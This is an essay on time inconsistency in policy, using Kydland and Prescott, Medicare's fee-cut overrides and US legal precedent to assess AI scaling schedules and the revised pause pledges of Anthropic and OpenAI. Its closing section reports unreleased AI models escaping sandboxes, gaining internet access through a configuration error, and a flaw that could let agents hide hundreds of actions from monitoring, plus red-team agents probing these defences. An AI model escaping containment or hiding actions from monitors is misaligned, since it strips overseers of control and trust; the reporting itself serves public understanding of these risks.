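Congress moved the limits on car exhaust when carmakers could not meet them, and EPA rewrote the fuel targets years after the law required it to. Even a capable, well-informed government that wants only what is best for the public has trouble keeping to a schedule, because the best plan to announce may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to act. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

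### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses a flood plain to illustrate the problem. It would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will not build dams or levees. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, and the government will do it. People expect this, so they build there despite the announcement.

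The same problem arises with promises, such as patents, as well as with threats. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it. But if inventors expected the government to cancel their patents, they would have less reason to invent.

A scaling schedule could fail in the same way as the flood-plain policy. Suppose a regulator announces in 2028 that the ceiling will rise in January 2029 only if developers have built certain safeguards, which cost $3 billion. The higher ceiling would bring $10 billion in benefits, of which developers would keep $6 billion. Without the safeguards, the larger models would also do $8 billion of expected harm to other people. Assume the safeguards would prevent all of that harm.

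| Net gain in $ billions | Ceiling rises | Ceiling stays |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built | Society 7, developers 3 | Society −3, developers −3 |
| No safeguards | Society 2, developers 6 | Society 0, developers 0 |

If developers believe the announcement, they build the safeguards, because they gain $3 billion by doing so and nothing otherwise. But if they haven't built them by January, the regulator must choose between a gain of $2 billion for society and no gain at all, so it raises the ceiling anyway. Developers can work this out in 2028, so they skip the safeguards and earn $6 billion. Society then gains $2 billion, instead of the $7 billion it would have gained if developers had expected the regulator to keep its word.

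If the expected harm were $12 billion instead of $8 billion, the regulator would want to keep the ceiling where it was in January, and developers would believe its threat to do so. The problem arises when raising the ceiling is dangerous but still looks slightly better than leaving it unchanged.

Kydland and Prescott state the problem generally for two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the policy they expect later. If the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond, the best plan for the second period satisfies

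∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The last term, which begins with ∂X₁/∂π₂, is the effect of the expected policy on what people do in the first period. By the second period, those decisions have been made, so a government that reconsiders its plan drops the term and usually chooses a different policy. It would stick to the plan only if the expected policy had not influenced those decisions, or if the decisions made no difference to society.

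The problem arises even when nobody is short-sighted or ignorant. Stokey (2003) stresses in *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years* that it persists even if every household in a society has the same tastes.

### What it costs to tie a regulator's hands

One remedy is to give the decision to an independent body that cares more about the danger than the government does. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a regulator that counted each dollar of harm as $1.50 would put the harm at $12 billion and keep the ceiling down, so its threat would work.

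The same regulator would sometimes be too strict. If the safeguards reduced the harm only to $7 billion, raising the ceiling would still be worth $3 billion to society, but the regulator would count the harm as $10.5 billion and refuse. Independence is also hard to guarantee. If a president can dismiss the regulator's head at will, developers will focus more on what the president wants.

A government can also make its announcements harder to change, for instance by requiring a supermajority or promising compensation. In the example, if breaking its word cost the government the equivalent of $3 billion, it would keep the ceiling down, because raising the ceiling would gain it only $2 billion. It could still change course if new evidence showed that a change was worth more than $3 billion, but it would also stick to the plan when good evidence favoured a change worth $2.5 billion.

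Such barriers may be weaker than they look. A British law of 2011 required two-thirds of the House of Commons to support an early election. In October 2019 the government failed to get two-thirds, and the next day the Commons passed a short bill to hold the election anyway. The bill needed only an ordinary majority.

An automatic trigger removes officials' discretion, and with it the temptation to misuse it, at least until someone changes the law. But the government then cannot correct for anything the drafters did not foresee, such as the late tax payments that may have decided whether California met one of its conditions for a pause in 2020.

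A law could let the regulator delay a scheduled increase in an AI ceiling by making a finding, but require a new statute to raise the ceiling early. But developers would then have reason to doubt that they would get the increase even if they paid for the safeguards, just as inventors have reason to doubt that an unreliable patent will protect their work.

### Seventeen overrides of Medicare's fee cuts

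Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors according to a national list of fees. In 1997 Congress tied yearly changes in those fees to a spending target, through a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate. If spending on doctors' services exceeded the target, the formula cut later fees to recover the excess.

Spending went above the target in 2002, and fees fell by 4.8% that year. Congress then passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to override further cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). The longest override lasted two years and the shortest a month.

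Five successive laws set the fees for 2010, and three times that year an override expired before Congress passed the next one. The first two gaps did little harm because Medicare is not allowed to pay electronic claims until two weeks after they arrive. The third gap lasted more than three weeks, so Congress had to restore the fees retroactively.

At first, the formula could not cut fees by more than 7% a year, which spread recovery of the excess over time. But the excess grew with each override until recovering it would have taken more than ten years. From December 2006, Congress wrote each override so that when it expired, Medicare had to calculate fees as if the override had never passed.

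To see the difference, suppose a formula calls for a 5% cut every year and Congress freezes fees for five years. Under a catch-up rule, the cut that then falls due is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or about 23% in a single day. With a limit of 7% a year, fees would take about four years to fall that far.

| Date | Cut due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4.8% | Took effect |
| January 2012 | 27.4% | Congress overrode it |
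| January 2013 | 26.5% | Congress overrode it |
| January 2014 | 20.1% | Congress overrode it |
| April 2015 | 21.2% | Took effect on paper, then Congress cancelled it |

The threatened cuts grew much larger over the decade, though not every year. They shrank after 2012 because spending on doctors had fallen below the target.

Budget rules helped keep the formula in law long after Congress had stopped following it. Official forecasters had to assume the cuts would happen, so cancelling them permanently counted as new spending. In July 2012 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. By February 2013 its estimate had fallen to $138 billion, which probably made repeal easier.

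Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, two weeks after the last cut had technically taken effect (Twiddy 2015, *Congress races calendar to repeal Medicare pay cut*). The new law replaced the formula with fee changes fixed in advance (AMA, *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*).

Each override was easy to defend because doctors might have turned away Medicare patients if their fees had fallen by a quarter. Congress probably lost little by overriding the cuts, because a doctor who ordered fewer tests would have lost income at once and barely changed the national total that determined next year's fees. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the expected policy had almost no effect on doctors' earlier decisions, so even a firm commitment would have achieved little.

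Larks's plan for AI has a milder form of this weakness, because one company's approved model raises the ceiling for competitors that spent nothing on making theirs safe. A catch-up rule would also make repeated delays easier to justify. A ceiling due to quadruple each year would have to jump 64-fold after a two-year delay, and few regulators would dare to allow that. The politics would differ, however, because doctors wanted every override, while AI developers would oppose most delays.

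### What one Congress can impose on the next

If Congress passed a scaling schedule in 2027, the law would bind developers and the regulator, but not the Congress elected in 2028. The Supreme Court wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of a later one. Even if the law required a two-thirds majority to change the schedule, a later Congress could repeal that requirement and the schedule together by ordinary legislation.

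The government can bind itself more firmly by contract. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress withdrew it. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) that Congress could change the rules but the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. The government could promise to compensate AI developers if it delayed a scheduled step. This would make the timetable more credible, but it would also make a regulator hesitate to order a badly needed delay.

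Even without such promises, laws are hard to repeal. A repeal faces the same filibuster and veto as any new AI bill. Congress overrode the Medicare formula for twelve years before it agreed on a replacement. The European Union, by contrast, took about eight months to move the AI Act's dates when it switched to fixed ones.

### Findings and vetoes

Congress can pass a rule that takes effect only if an official finds that a condition is met. A tariff law of 1890 let sugar, coffee and some other goods into the United States duty-free, but required the president to suspend the exemption for countries whose duties on American products he considered unfair. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Field v. Clark* (1892), reasoning that Congress had made the policy and the president only determined when its condition was met.

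In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed the president to adjust tariffs to offset differences between American and foreign production costs because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test courts still use.

The Court applied it again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the charges that fund phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The law sets no maximum in dollars, but it requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough for the purposes it describes. The Court ruled six to three that this was specific enough. It also let the FCC rely on financial forecasts from a private company, because the FCC made the final decision.

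A clause would very likely pass this test if it let a regulator delay the next ceiling when developers had not shown that they could contain the current models. Private evaluators could test the models, as long as a public official decided whether to delay. A clause that let the regulator set any ceiling for any reason would be much easier to challenge. The Constitution may also limit how independent the regulator can be. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in 2025, wrote separately that giving such powers to agencies outside the president's control raises further constitutional questions.

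Congress cannot give one of its chambers a veto over executive decisions. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the country, and the House of Representatives voted alone to reverse that decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the reversal was a legislative act, so both chambers had to pass it and present it to the president.

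An American law therefore could not copy the European procedure for changing the AI Act's compute threshold, in which the Parliament can block a change without the Council's agreement. Congress could make the regulator wait while it considered a joint resolution against an increase, but a president who favoured faster scaling could veto the resolution. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a single increase. Opponents would be in a much stronger position if the original law kept the ceiling in place until Congress voted to raise it.

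### When an agency postpones its own rule

An American agency cannot postpone a rule just because it wants to reconsider it. In 2017 the EPA suspended parts of a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas sites for 90 days. The Clean Air Act allows a pause of up to three months while the EPA reconsiders a rule, but only if someone raises an important objection that they had no practical chance to raise earlier.

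In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit found that the industry had been able to raise its objections in time, and struck down EPA's suspension of the rule. The court treated postponing a rule as a way of amending it, so EPA needed either specific statutory authority or the full procedure for changing a rule, including public comment.

EPA did use the full procedure to delay a rule on preventing chemical accidents by 20 months. The same court overturned that delay in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018). Congress had limited such delays to three months, and the court held that EPA could not use its general power to make rules to avoid that limit.

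In both cases the court protected people who would have benefited from stricter rules. Under an AI schedule, the same reasoning would protect developers waiting for the ceiling to rise. If the law did not mention delay, a regulator that discovered a serious danger in December probably could not stop a January increase in time. If the law allowed a single delay of six months, courts would probably enforce that limit even if the danger had grown. Only Congress could then allow more time, as it did for carmakers in 1974.

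### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can change its own policy more easily than a government can change a law. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the safeguards were ready, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". This was a voluntary ceiling on capability, with no dates and no limit on how long a pause could last. (The wording appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi.)

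The pledge always had exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit that AI had become dangerous and press the US government to regulate it.

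The pledge did influence what the company did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes how the policy gave busy teams a shared goal. The goal could motivate people even if they weren't certain that Anthropic would pause, because missing a standard the company had set for itself would have been embarrassing enough.

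But Anthropic also changed its requirements as it approached them. In May 2025, the month it first applied the third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks.

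Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the pledge to pause. The remaining threshold for AI research is much higher. A model reaches it only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

### Why the company changed its mind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports.

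In a separate announcement, Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. Federal politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

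Karnofsky thinks the old policy also put Anthropic's staff under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had might have forced the company to pause for years. More generally, he argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to write good binding commitments years ahead, and that a bad one can divert effort from more useful safety work.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the promise may seldom apply. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its competitors with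 such models can show strong safety measures and it cannot match those measures.

### Broken promise or better policy

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He argues that they benefited greatly from this impression because it made working at Anthropic more acceptable to people worried about AI. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

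Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and does not think Anthropic should have kept the pledge, but he wants the company held to account for breaking its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that he had never had any faith in the pledge. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a pledge the company could change at any time was never a commitment.

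Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to say so openly than to keep a promise it would not honour. But they point out that a pause would have been a strong public signal of danger, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk while carrying on will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

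Time inconsistency fits part of this history. The pledge brought Anthropic trust and staff early, but would be harder to honour later, increasingly so as the models improved. But the problem Kydland and Prescott describe arises without any new information, and Anthropic had learned something since 2023, particularly about how little its tests could prove. Competition is a weaker excuse, because the company had known about it from the start. Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

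The usual remedies were also missing or weak. The thresholds were meant to work as automatic triggers, but Anthropic's staff had to judge whether a model had crossed them. The chief executive and another officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, but the trust cannot veto a change under this procedure. California's law binds Anthropic only to its separate legal framework, which the company may also amend.

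Anthropic stated in an April update that it remains free to pause even when its policy does not require it. In November, it postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay while other research continues probably does not meet that condition, but Anthropic did postpone the run without a pledge requiring it to.

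### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. This followed the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

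In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with much of their internal use. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. But the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, the date Press Trust of India gives for the incident.

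OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults the agents had used, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

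OpenAI has resumed training without internet access. It did not announce this until 23 October, more than three weeks after restarting (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

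OpenAI set the condition for resuming and judged for itself when it had met that condition. The pauses show that a leading developer will stop work after a serious failure, at least when it has specific faults to repair and expects to restart within weeks. A company would find it much harder to stop because of inconclusive tests, like those for Astra, since it would not know what to fix or how long its competitors would have to catch up.
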